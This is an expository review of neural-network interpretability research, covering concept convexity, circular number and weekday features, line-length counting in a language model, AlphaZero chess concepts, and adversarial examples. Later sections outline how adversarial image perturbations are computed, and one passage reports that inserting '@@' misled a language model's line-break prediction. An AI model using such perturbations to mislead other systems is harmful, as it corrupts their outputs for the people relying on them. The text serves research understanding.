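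The proof holds whatever the classes are. Someone could sort photographs by whether their file names have an odd or even number of letters, and train an output layer to predict this. Its predictions on new photographs would be little better than guesses, but both classes would still fill convex regions. The output layer that Tětková and colleagues added to the pretrained image network was right only 47% of the time, yet all of its regions were perfectly convex. Convexity in the last layer is therefore no evidence that a network's concepts are human-like, or even accurate.

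The theorem does not cover earlier layers, where regions can be non-convex or fall into several pieces. Convexity there may still come partly from the network's design. Besides the averaging in attention, Tětková and colleagues point to the many artificial neurons that respond to everything on one side of a flat boundary. In a transformer, where each layer only adds to the previous vector, regions shortly before the output may also be nearly convex because the final regions must be convex. Fel and colleagues cite the convexity findings when they connect their geometry to Gärdenfors's theory. The findings would support that connection more strongly if human concepts turned out to be more convex than arbitrary classes a network had learned equally well.

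The supplement reports an experiment that comes closer to such a comparison. The researchers used 24 variants of standard clustering methods to group 5,000 photographs by their activations in the last layer of a pretrained network, without labels. The more convex the groups were, the better they matched the human labels, with a correlation of 0.91 by one measure of the match and 0.63 by another. This suggests that convexity can help identify groups people would recognise. However, the variants differed in method and number of groups, and a poor method could produce groups that are neither convex nor recognisable.

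### Convexity and people's odd-one-out choices

Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2024) tested directly whether convexity goes with human-like similarity in *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*. They took the base and large versions of three vision transformers, ViT, BEiT and data2vec, and measured the graph convexity of 27 broad categories into which people had sorted everyday objects. Because these categories came from people and not from the models' outputs, the softmax theorem doesn't guarantee that they are convex in any layer.

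The researchers derived each model's odd-one-out choices from the cosine similarities of its activations. Agreement is the share of these choices that matched a person's. Chance agreement is 33%, and the ceiling is about 67%.

They then compared pretrained models with versions fine-tuned to classify photographs. Separately, they optimised the pretrained models for agreement with people, using the same kind of linear map that Muttenthaler and colleagues applied to SigLIP. The table shows the resulting changes in the last layer, in percentage points.

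| Model | Fine-tuning: convexity | Fine-tuning: agreement | Optimising for agreement: agreement | Optimising for agreement: convexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT base | +16.0 | +6.6 | +15.4 | +1.7 |
| ViT large | +9.6 | +10.0 | +13.8 | −1.3 |
| BEiT base | +44.3 | +1.3 | +13.1 | +5.0 |
| BEiT large | +51.5 | −0.7 | +12.4 | +4.0 |
| data2vec base | +26.1 | −7.4 | +13.6 | +3.6 |
| data2vec large | +14.1 | −6.4 | +13.6 | +5.7 |
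| Average | +26.9 | +0.58 | +13.7 | +3.1 |

Fine-tuning made the human categories much more convex in every model, but its effect on agreement ranged from a loss of 7.4 points to a gain of 10. ViT large, which gained the least convexity, gained the most agreement, while BEiT large, which gained the most convexity, lost a little agreement. The average change across the six models was 0.58 points, which is compatible with no overall effect given how much the models differ.

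Even without fine-tuning, a model could have fairly convex categories and almost no agreement with people. In the last layer of the pretrained ViT base, convexity was 56.5%, compared with about 4% for random labels across 27 categories. The model's agreement with people was 34.7%, barely better than guessing.

Optimising for agreement raised convexity slightly in five of the six models. Dorszewski and colleagues take this as a sign of a causal link, but the effect is small and depends on the layer and the model. In the middle layers, agreement rose by 9.7 points and convexity by only 0.4. When the researchers optimised the fine-tuned models in the same way, agreement in the last layer rose by 14.1 points but convexity fell by 2.5.

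Euclidean convexity could not have changed if the map is reversible, because such a map keeps straight lines straight. But graph convexity can change, because stretching the space changes which inputs are neighbours.

An example shows how a map can make a model agree with people without affecting convexity. Suppose a model represents each object with two numbers. The first is positive for food and negative for vehicles, and the second is positive for red things and negative for yellow ones. An apple is at (1, 2), a lemon at (1, −2) and a red car at (−1, 2). The cosine similarity is 0.6 for the apple and the car, −0.6 for the apple and the lemon, and −1 for the lemon and the car, so the model picks the lemon as the odd one out.

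Multiplying the first number by 4 moves the apple to (4, 2), the lemon to (4, −2) and the car to (−4, 2). The similarity is now 0.6 for the apple and the lemon and −0.6 for the apple and the car, so the model picks the car, as most people presumably would. The stretch doesn't change which regions are convex, so we can't use Euclidean convexity to tell which of these two spaces is more human-like.

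### Why the relationship changes between layers

Whether convexity and agreement rise together depends on the layer. In the first half of the models' layers, the correlation between them was 0.91. In the second half it was 0.4 for pretrained models and −0.54 for fine-tuned ones. The figures for BEiT large show how this happens:

| BEiT large | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
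| Pretrained: convexity | 10.6% | 48.8% | 20.2% |
| Pretrained: agreement | 36.6% | 44.5% | 37.0% |
| Fine-tuned: convexity | 10.4% | 56.4% | 71.7% |
| Fine-tuned: agreement | 36.8% | 47.4% | 36.3% |

Both scores rise until the middle layer. After that, agreement falls in both versions of the model. Convexity also falls in the pretrained version but keeps rising in the fine-tuned one, which makes the correlation negative.

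Dorszewski and colleagues suggest that the early layers build up concepts and the later ones use them for the model's task. BEiT and data2vec learned by filling in hidden parts of images, so their later layers may return to the visual details needed for that task. A fine-tuned classifier has to separate apples, lemons and cars, but its training does not reward placing apples closer to lemons than to cars. It can make each class more compact and lose the similarities between classes that odd-one-out choices depend on. This explanation fits the results, though the researchers did not test it separately.

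The correlation of 0.91 in the early layers is also weaker evidence of a link than it looks, because any two quantities that increase steadily from layer to layer will correlate strongly, even if neither affects the other. Researchers could test for a closer connection by comparing many models at the same depth to see whether those with more convex categories also agree better with people.

Convexity and human-like similarity often develop together early in a network, but training can increase one and leave the other unchanged or reduce it, so neither can be used to measure the other. A researcher who wants to know whether a model groups objects as people do has to compare it with people rather than rely on a high convexity score.

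### Whether people understand convex concepts more easily

Convexity could still help people understand a network, even if it does not make the network's judgments more human. Jensen (2025) quotes Tětková in a university news article, *Peeking inside AI brains machines learn like us*, as saying that properties such as convexity bring researchers closer to machines that "think" in more comprehensible ways. But the preprint and supplement measure only the networks, not whether people understand them better.

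The closest evidence comes from experiments with invented rules and words, several of which Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026) review in *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals*. Adults learned convex rules more easily than non-convex ones, and so did baboons. *Constraints on the lexicons of human languages have cognitive roots* reports that baboons favoured rules like "between 40% and 80% red" over rules like "around 30% red or 100% red". In a larger study, Ramotowska and colleagues taught adults new words for quantities. A word meaning "between 3 and 6" was easier to learn than one meaning "an even number", but this advantage appeared only after the researchers controlled for differences in how people approached learning.

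People also seem reluctant to accept that a single word's meaning has a gap in it. In *What Homophones Say about Words*, Dautriche and Chemla (2016) showed adults three objects with the same made-up name and asked which other objects had that name. When the objects were animals, people extended the name to an animal in the middle of a small gap between the examples 98% of the time, but to one in the middle of a large gap only 59% of the time. If an animal in the large gap had a different name, the figure fell to 43%. From further experiments, Dautriche and Chemla conclude that adults are more likely to assume that two words sound alike, such as "bat" the animal and "bat" in baseball, than that one word has a meaning with a gap.

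Someone who studies a non-convex feature in a network might likewise describe it as two ordinary concepts joined by an "or". They could then predict the feature well without finding a single name for it. A test of whether convexity aids understanding should therefore score people's predictions as well as the names they suggest.

A test of whether convexity itself helps people understand a network's concepts would need four groups of concepts: convex and human-like, convex but not human-like, human-like but not convex, and neither. Researchers could measure human-likeness with odd-one-out choices. The groups should match in how common the concepts are and how much their members vary. Participants would look at examples of each concept, predict whether new images belong to it, and then try to explain it. If convexity helps, people should do better on convex concepts than on non-convex ones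 that are equally human-like.

Nobody seems to have run this experiment on concepts taken from a network. Even if people learned the convex concepts faster, that would not show that interpretable concepts must be convex. A single non-convex concept would still count against that requirement if people learned, however slowly, to predict reliably which new items belong to it.

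## Unfamiliar features that people have come to understand

A small network that does clock arithmetic uses non-convex concepts that people can predict and explain. On a 12-hour clock, 7 hours after 8 o'clock is 3 o'clock, because 15 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 12. This is called addition modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 113 and worked out the transformers' method from their weights and activations.

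### Adding numbers by turning

The researchers trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. At first it memorised these pairs and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it also answered almost all the other pairs correctly. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

By then, the network stored each number as an angle. On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240 degrees and 7 at 210. Adding these angles gives 450 degrees, a full turn plus 90 degrees, which is 3 o'clock.

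The network holds each angle as a cosine and a sine, and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 240 and 210 degrees, the first line gives (−0.5)(−0.87) − (−0.87)(−0.5) = 0, and the second gives (−0.87)(−0.87) + (−0.5)(−0.5) ≈ 1. The point (0, 1) is at 90 degrees. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer's point and (0, 1). The answer 3 scores 1, but 2 and 4 score almost as high, at 0.87.

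The network widens the margin by repeating the calculation on circles with other step sizes. Suppose a second circle has 150 degrees per hour. On this circle, 3 again scores 1, but 2 and 4 score −0.87. When the network adds the scores from both circles, 3 gets 2 points, while 2 and 4 get none. The next-highest answers, 1 and 5, get 1 point each.

In the main experiment, the transformer used five such circles. On one of them, each step of 1 is a turn of about 166 degrees, so consecutive numbers are almost opposite each other and numbers 50 apart are neighbours. No human quality dimension orders numbers like this. But a formula based on the five circles accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Removing the frequencies of these circles reduced accuracy to chance, while removing all other frequencies slightly improved performance. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic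 Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric method in a network that does modular addition with images.

When the network has stored both numbers but not yet combined them, each pair can be described by its two cosines and two sines. On a 12-hour clock, the pairs (8, 7) and (2, 1) both have the answer 3. Since 8 is opposite 2 and 7 is opposite 1, the midpoint between the pairs is (0, 0, 0, 0). The pairs (5, 4) and (11, 10), whose answer is 9, have the same midpoint, and every other answer also has two such pairs. This point can belong to only one answer's region, so at least eleven of the twelve regions are not convex. With 113 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but averaging all the pairs with a given answer gives the same central point.

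Anyone who knows the method can predict every answer and explain how the network reaches it. The convexity requirement therefore fails if it applies to this stage. If it applies only to the last layer, it can't separate classes people can understand from classes they can't, because all classes in such networks are convex there.

### Circles for days and months

Language models also represent some concepts as circles, although nobody trained them specifically on clock arithmetic. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped similar directions from sparse autoencoders and found circles for weekdays and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They then tested whether models use such circles to complete sentences like "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions right. Llama 3 8B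 got 29 and 143 right.

The researchers moved the activation for one day to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. They also tried positions inside and outside the circle, and found that the answer depended mainly on the angle. But having a circle does not guarantee that a model can do the arithmetic. GPT-2 has one too, and it got only 8 weekday questions right.

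Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B adds months as ordinary numbers rather than by turning around the circle of months. Asked for the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 into February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation from the sum "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying in the other direction made it complete a sum with 14, or sometimes 114. Such transfers gave the predicted number, or that number plus 100, more than 60% of the time.

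The model computes the sum using circles, but they repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, which suits decimal numbers rather than a twelve-month year. The same 28 neurons in one layer help to add months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. Engels and colleagues intervened on the word for the starting day or month, but this addition happens later, at the end of the question. The circle of months could therefore represent the starting month without being used for the addition itself. This would reconcile the two studies, though they used different models.

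Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, tested how much the number circles explain. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to make these circles more regular, without using the correct answers. Its accuracy on a harder set of month questions rose from 36.3% to 73.3%, about the same as after ordinary training on the answers (71.9%). But when they copied only the improved circles into the original model, accuracy reached 37.3%. The description of the circles was good enough to train with, but training must also have changed something else that affected accuracy.

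Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) conclude in *Spokes, not a Ring* that the model represents the weekdays as seven separate states arranged in a circle. Engels and colleagues had noticed that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. But Gupta and colleagues found that clock times shift a day by at most 6.3 degrees, when neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and that phrases like "very rainy" shift it by similar amounts. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by about a minute, while a step of the same size in a direction associated with time of day changed it by one to two hours.

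People recognised the circle immediately because they already think of the week as a cycle. This made the feature easy to name, but it also encouraged assumptions about how the models add and what lies between the days. Further experiments supported neither assumption.

### Counting the characters in a line

People can usually see when they are running out of space on a line, so they rarely count characters. A language model can't see the page. It receives a list of tokens, with no indication of how many characters each one contains. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) investigates how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, still puts line breaks in the right places.

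In the main example, lines can have up to 50 characters and the current one has 42. The next word is "aluminum", which needs 10 characters including the space before it and the full stop after it. Only 8 remain, so the model starts a new line. In a matching example where the next word is "tin", the model continues on the same line.

The researchers found ten features that track the number of characters since the last line break. Each is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and together they trace a twisting curve in a six-dimensional part of the latent space. A linear probe predicts the count almost perfectly (R² = 0.985), which on its own could wrongly suggest that the model stores the count along a straight line.

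The curve lets the model compare the count with the line's width. An attention head compares two vectors by their dot product. If the model stored both quantities along a straight line, the dot product would be proportional to count times width, so it would increase steadily with the count whether or not the line was nearly full. With curves, the head can rotate one to line up with the other, so that each count matches a slightly larger width. The dot product is then greatest shortly before the end of the line.

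One attention head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model combines several heads that respond at different distances from the end of the line. It stores the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular parts of the latent space. A flat boundary can then separate the words that fit from those that don't, just as a straight cut through the parabola separated saleable from unsaleable fruit.

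Gurnee and colleagues replaced the count with the average activation for a different count. This changed where the model broke the line, confirming that the model uses the count. They also used their explanation to find a way to mislead the model. The heads that find the previous line break sometimes attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in records of changes to code. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the example about aluminium without changing the line's length, the model no longer predicted the line break. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

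The feature "characters since the last line break" is easy to understand once someone has pointed it out, but it was harder to find. The researchers began with probes and made little progress, partly because they had not thought to distinguish the number of characters so far on the line from the line's width. Features found without labels helped, but they seemed only "vaguely about newlines" until the researchers tested them on text written for the purpose.

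Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe a feature as a dimension along which a model learns to distinguish inputs because doing so improves its predictions. This explains why a model would count characters when readers do not. Counting helps the model predict line breaks, but people don't need to know how long each line is to read the text.

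### Whose stone it is, and where the rabbit is not

In the Othello study, which Neel Nanda also led, researchers again started with the wrong quantity. They looked for the colour of each stone, but the model represented whether the stone belonged to the player about to move. A black stone is "mine" on Black's turn and "yours" on White's, even if it stays black throughout. This suits a model that predicts moves for both players, because the same rules apply on every turn. Human players also think in terms of their own and their opponent's stones, so the feature matched a human concept, though not the one the researchers had tried first.

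Fel and colleagues found features in the vision model DINOv2 that take longer to describe. They measured how much each entry in their sparse autoencoder's dictionary contributed to classifying photographs. For many classes, including rabbits, foxes and cats, one of the most important entries was active almost everywhere except on the animal. It was not simply detecting background, because it stopped being active when the researchers removed the animal from the image. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" features. The one for rabbits is active on a patch if two things are true:

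- there is a rabbit somewhere in the image;
- this patch is not part of it.

No everyday word means what this feature represents, but its description uses only "rabbit", "somewhere" and "not". A heat map of the feature would highlight the grass around a rabbit, which could easily mislead someone who did not know the description into thinking that the network recognises rabbits by grass. The grass patches can contain information about the rabbit because attention in DINOv2 lets each patch collect information from the others.

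The "Elsewhere" feature may exclude the rabbit's own patches because of the autoencoder rather than the model. The autoencoder uses only about eight entries per patch. If DINOv2 encodes the rabbit's presence in every patch, entries for ears and fur might already carry that information on the rabbit itself, leaving the general entry active only elsewhere. Beckmann and Queloz list a similar problem, called absorption, among the known limitations of sparse autoencoders. Researchers could check this by measuring whether the original activations of the rabbit's own patches also point in the direction of the "Elsewhere" feature. If they do, the model represents the rabbit's presence everywhere and the exclusion comes from the autoencoder.

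### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Researchers came to understand all these features by studying the network. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) also tried to teach a network's concepts to other people. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, they searched AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself, for concepts that chess players might lack.

AlphaZero uses a neural network together with a search through possible moves and replies. For a given position, the researchers compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred with weaker ones that it had considered. They looked for a vector v such that

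v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ is the network's activation vector along the preferred continuation and z⁻ is the one along a weaker continuation. Among the vectors that met this condition, they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which encourages most of the entries to be zero. The result measures something that AlphaZero's preferred moves increase. Reversing the inequality finds something they avoid. To concentrate on difficult ideas, the researchers used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero of different strengths disagreed about the best move.

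They then filtered the vectors in two ways:

- **Teachability.** They trained a weaker version of AlphaZero to copy the stronger one's moves in positions that exemplified a concept, and tested it on other positions of the same kind. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
- **Novelty.** They tried to rebuild each vector from the main patterns in the network's activations, using 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave the better fit. This removed another 27.1% of those that remained.

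Fewer than 2 in 100 concepts passed both filters. The novelty test compares a concept with recorded human games, so it doesn't rule out that some players know the idea but rarely have a chance to use it.

Four grandmasters, all rated above 2600, took part in the human study. They first solved four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and calculations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

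| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 36 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 36 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 36 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 48 |

These percentages are consistent with 12 puzzles per test for each of the first three players and 16 for the fourth. If so, the four players together found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before the training and 24 of 52 after it, and the fourth player improved by one puzzle.

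All four players improved, but Schut and colleagues describe no control group that took both tests without training or trained with AlphaZero's moves from unrelated positions. The players may have improved partly through practice or by learning what AlphaZero's moves are generally like. The new puzzles may also have been easier, and the researchers acknowledge that difficulty could vary. They did make a similar comparison for the weaker version of AlphaZero, which learned much less from random positions than from positions chosen for the concept.

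One of the concepts involves improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In one puzzle, a grandmaster wanted to move a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it to a different square, to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opponent's king, then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The weakness made a later queen sacrifice possible. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the training and two of four afterwards. The training did not always work. On another concept, which prioritizes gaining space over winning back lost material, one player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the training but missed it in a different puzzle afterwards.

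The grandmasters discussed these ideas using established terms such as pawn weaknesses and opening lines. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in which concepts it treats as relevant to a position. Human players learn rules such as bringing the king to safety early, while AlphaZero breaks them more readily.

AlphaZero might therefore use familiar chess dimensions with unfamiliar weights, much as a person gives more weight to an apple's taste when eating it and to its shape when throwing it. That would be compatible with the domain requirement. The researchers found links between the new vectors and concepts people had already labelled, such as space and recapturing. But they do not report how much of each vector these known concepts leave unexplained, so we cannot tell whether the vectors reflect a new weighting or a new dimension.

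### Chess strategy with dimensions chosen in advance

Banaee and Lowry (2025), in *Abstract Concept Modelling in Conceptual Spaces*, began with human concepts instead. They describe each chess position by seven dimensions, which they chose and grouped into three domains:

- **Territory:** control of the centre, and flow, which is how well the pieces coordinate.
- **Force:** material, mobility and space.
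- **Conflict:** pressure on the opponent and one's own vulnerability.

In this space, strategies such as a king attack or a positional sacrifice are sets of convex regions. Each game is represented by two paths through the space, one for White and one for Black, because the same position looks different to each player. The program recognises a strategy when a path stays in that strategy's region for several moves and heads towards the region's centre.

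Banaee and Lowry demonstrated this with two annotated games. In Mikhail Tal's 1962 game against Hans-Joachim Hecht, White's path stayed in the king-attack region for three moves after move 15, when commentators also described an attack. In Tigran Petrosian's 1961 game against Luděk Pachman, the program recognised a positional sacrifice. Banaee and Lowry call this a proof of concept and say it needs testing on many more games.

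The paper draws the boundaries of the regions by hand, and where they belong is not always obvious. It describes a king attack as having low vulnerability in one passage and high vulnerability in another. The domains are also looser than Gärdenfors's, because they group dimensions by their role in chess rather than by whether people can separate them.

A person can follow this program's reasoning because people built it from their own concepts, but studying the program does not show what a network like AlphaZero has learned. One could combine the two approaches by placing the positions that exemplify an AlphaZero concept in the seven-dimensional space. If a rule based on the seven dimensions could pick out new examples of the concept, those dimensions would be enough to describe it. If no such rule worked, the concept would depend on something the dimensions leave out, though that could still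 be another familiar chess idea.

### Whether the domain requirement survives

In the cases where researchers have a clear description of a feature, they found it by relating the feature to mathematics or concepts they already had. How far this took them varies across the four senses of "interpretable":

| Feature | Name | Predict | Change | Explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers as angles | yes | yes | yes | yes |
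| Circle of weekdays | yes | partly | yes | partly |
| Characters in a line | yes | yes | yes | mostly |
| "Elsewhere" features | in a sentence | partly | not tested | no |
| AlphaZero's new concepts | only loosely | 24 of 52 moves | not tested on these concepts | no |

The feature in the first row is a counterexample to the domain requirement if human domains include only what people perceive or ordinarily use to compare things. Nobody experiences numbers as turns of 166 degrees, but people can describe, predict, alter and explain the feature.

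The requirement still holds if human domains also include anything people have learned from mathematics. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that the network represents numbers as rotations and composes them, and mathematicians understood rotations long before anyone built a neural network. But if every dimension that people come to understand counts as human, no successful interpretation could refute the requirement, and it would no longer restrict which networks are interpretable.

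A more useful version of the requirement would be that people can describe a feature with concepts they had before studying the network. All the clearly described cases meet this condition, including the "Elsewhere" features. These cases support the requirement less than they seem to, because researchers tend to choose problems whose mathematics they already know, such as addition and dates. Beckmann and Queloz expect that some features will not correspond to human concepts.

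This version would be false if people could learn to recognise a feature from examples but could not describe it in terms they already had. AlphaZero's concepts are the closest candidates, and an extension of the grandmaster study could test them. Grandmasters who had learned a concept would explain it in words to equally strong players who had not seen the training puzzles. If those players did as well on new puzzles as the grandmasters who had trained, existing chess language would be enough to convey the concept. If the trained grandmasters improved but neither the players who heard the explanation nor a control group trained on unrelated positions did, the grandmasters would have learned something from the examples that their explanations did not convey.

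## Predictive image features that people cannot see

Image classifiers respond to some patterns that people can't see, whereas the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves could see every piece on the board. In a well-known example, a network recognised a panda in a photograph, but classified it as a gibbon after the photograph was changed too faintly for people to notice. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples.

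To make an adversarial example, researchers usually compute how a slight change to each pixel would alter the network's score for the class they want. They then take many small steps that raise this score, while keeping the total change within a fixed limit. The change to each pixel can be tiny because the effects add up across the image. A 32 × 32 pixel colour image consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of these numbers and every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. Changing each number by 0.01 in the direction of its weight raises the score by 3,072 × 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 3.1. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 0.06.

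An adversarial example made for one network often fools others with different architectures and training data, which suggests that it depends on more than an accidental fault in the first network.

### Non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that images contain real patterns that predict the label but are invisible to people. Different networks learn the same patterns, so a change that disturbs those patterns fools all of the networks that learned them.

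They define a feature as any function f that gives each image x a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average of

min y · f(x + δ)

is also above zero, where the minimum is over all the small changes δ that an attacker may make. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. For example, suppose the average of y · f(x) is 0.9 for the shape of an animal's ears and 0.3 for a faint texture. If an attacker can lower the first by 0.1 and the second by 0.5, the ears still point to the right class, with an average of 0.8, but the texture now points to the wrong one, with −0.2. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network has reason to use both.

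### The relabelling experiment

To test whether non-robust features really predict labels, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on images whose labels looked wrong to people:

1. Train an ordinary network on correctly labelled images.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as "deer" for every cat.
3. Change the image slightly, so that the network assigns it to the target class.
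4. Label the changed image with the target class.
5. Train a new network on these images alone.
6. Test the new network on ordinary images with correct labels.

The experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and Restricted ImageNet, which has larger photographs. The table shows accuracy on the ordinary test images.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
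| Unchanged, correctly labelled | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed, target class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would get 10% of the CIFAR-10 images right. The fixed-rule result is the most surprising, because someone who learned from what these training images visibly show would call every new cat a deer and get almost everything wrong. The new network got 43.7% right, so the faint changes that had pushed cats towards "deer" must have contained something that also occurs in ordinary pictures of deer. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and got 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with the fixed rule.

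Ilyas and colleagues concluded that, as long as models rely on non-robust features, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. They recommended building human preferences into training instead. Their position comes close to the domain requirement, and it assumes that people could never learn to understand these features. People came to understand a language model's count of the characters in a line, which was also unfamiliar at first, but nobody has yet described most of the patterns in adversarial examples.

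### Leaks, copies and bugs

With random targets, visible features can leak into the new labels. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, give the example of a visible feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that an attack can shift by 0.1. Images labelled "cat" are an even mix of cats at 1.1 and dogs at −0.9, averaging 0.1, while images labelled "dog" average −0.1. A new network could learn from this small difference. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a simple classifier on robust features alone. It reached 23.5% accuracy with random targets but 6.81% with the fixed rule, which is worse than guessing. Leakage therefore accounts for some of the accuracy with random targets, but there is no sign of it with the fixed rule.

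Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are unaltered. He trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, and kept only the 18,768 training images it misclassified, labeled with its incorrect predictions. A new network trained on these reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set. Wallace concluded that the labels pass on what the first network has learned. Engstrom and colleagues agree, but reply that this helps the new network only if what the first one learned is predictive. For instance, if the first network labels a horse on grass "frog", the second can learn that green backgrounds suggest frogs, which is often true.

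Wrong labels alone are not evidence of invisible features, because a network could be relying on something visible, such as a green background. The fixed rule provides better evidence, because under it the visible content of every image points to the wrong answer.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that fooled one network but not ten others trained for the same task. They fooled a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for standard ones. He then repeated the experiment with the fixed rule:

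| Adversarial examples used in training | New network gives the correct class | New network follows the misleading rule |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Built not to transfer | 2.5% | 75.9% |

The new network learned nothing useful about ordinary images from the examples built not to transfer. Even with the standard examples, its predictions matched the visible content more often than the hidden patterns. When Nakkiran limited the changes in a different way, the predictions matched the hidden patterns slightly more often, 33.2% to 27.3%.

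Adversarial examples can therefore exploit either predictive patterns or bugs specific to one network, and Engstrom and colleagues say they never meant to deny this. Crawford and colleagues estimated how common each kind is by checking whether a change that fooled one network also affected four others that differed only in their random starting weights. About 40% of the successful changes had little effect on the other four networks when each pixel could change by at most 3 of 255 brightness levels, but only 0.2% had little effect when the limit was 8 levels.

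### Other kinds of training

All these networks learned from labelled images. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether non-robust features also help networks that learn in other ways. They made one set of images containing mainly the non-robust features of a standard network, by matching that network's internal activations rather than by relabelling, and another containing mainly robust features. They then trained networks on each set in four ways:

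- predicting labels;
- recognising altered copies of the same image;
- filling in hidden patches;
- removing added noise.

Finally, they trained a linear classifier on the features each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with ordinary images.

On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. The original work used only training on labels, and there the two kinds seemed almost equally useful, with 0.854 and 0.823. Adversarial examples also transferred well between architectures trained on labels but poorly between kinds of training, even when the architecture was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for only one kind of training.

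The relabelling result still holds, since the patterns do predict labels for networks trained on labels. The low ratio may also have a simpler cause. A network that learns by filling in hidden patches gains little from a faint pattern that mainly helps predict labels, so it may ignore a pattern that is really there.

### Features that share directions

More recent work explores whether the cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. The small overlaps between these directions, typically about 0.036 in a space of 768 dimensions, do little harm when few features are active. But an attacker can pick 100 unrelated features whose directions all lean slightly towards "deer" and activate each at a strength of 0.3. Together they add 100 × 0.3 × 0.036 ≈ 1.1 to the reading for "deer", as much as a real deer might.

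Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and training them to resist attacks reduced the superposition. The researchers could not change superposition directly in ResNet18, a standard image classifier, but sparse autoencoders reconstructed attack-resistant versions of it more accurately, which suggests less superposition. A strong attack also raised the average number of active autoencoder entries in the last stage from 126 to 351.

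*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2025) predicted adversarial attacks on small networks from the directions of their features. The best attack calculated this way closely matched the one a standard search found (cosine similarity 0.92 to 0.97). When each class had its own perpendicular direction, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Attacks transferred between networks 5% of the time when the networks arranged their features differently, and 98% of the time when the arrangements were nearly the same.

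Stevinson and colleagues also studied image classifiers with a narrow layer before the output. An attack that changed a classifier's label from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship", as expected from the directions in that layer. With ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. The classifier with two dimensions was also much less accurate (58.7% against 89.3%). The researchers say that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but is not the only cause.

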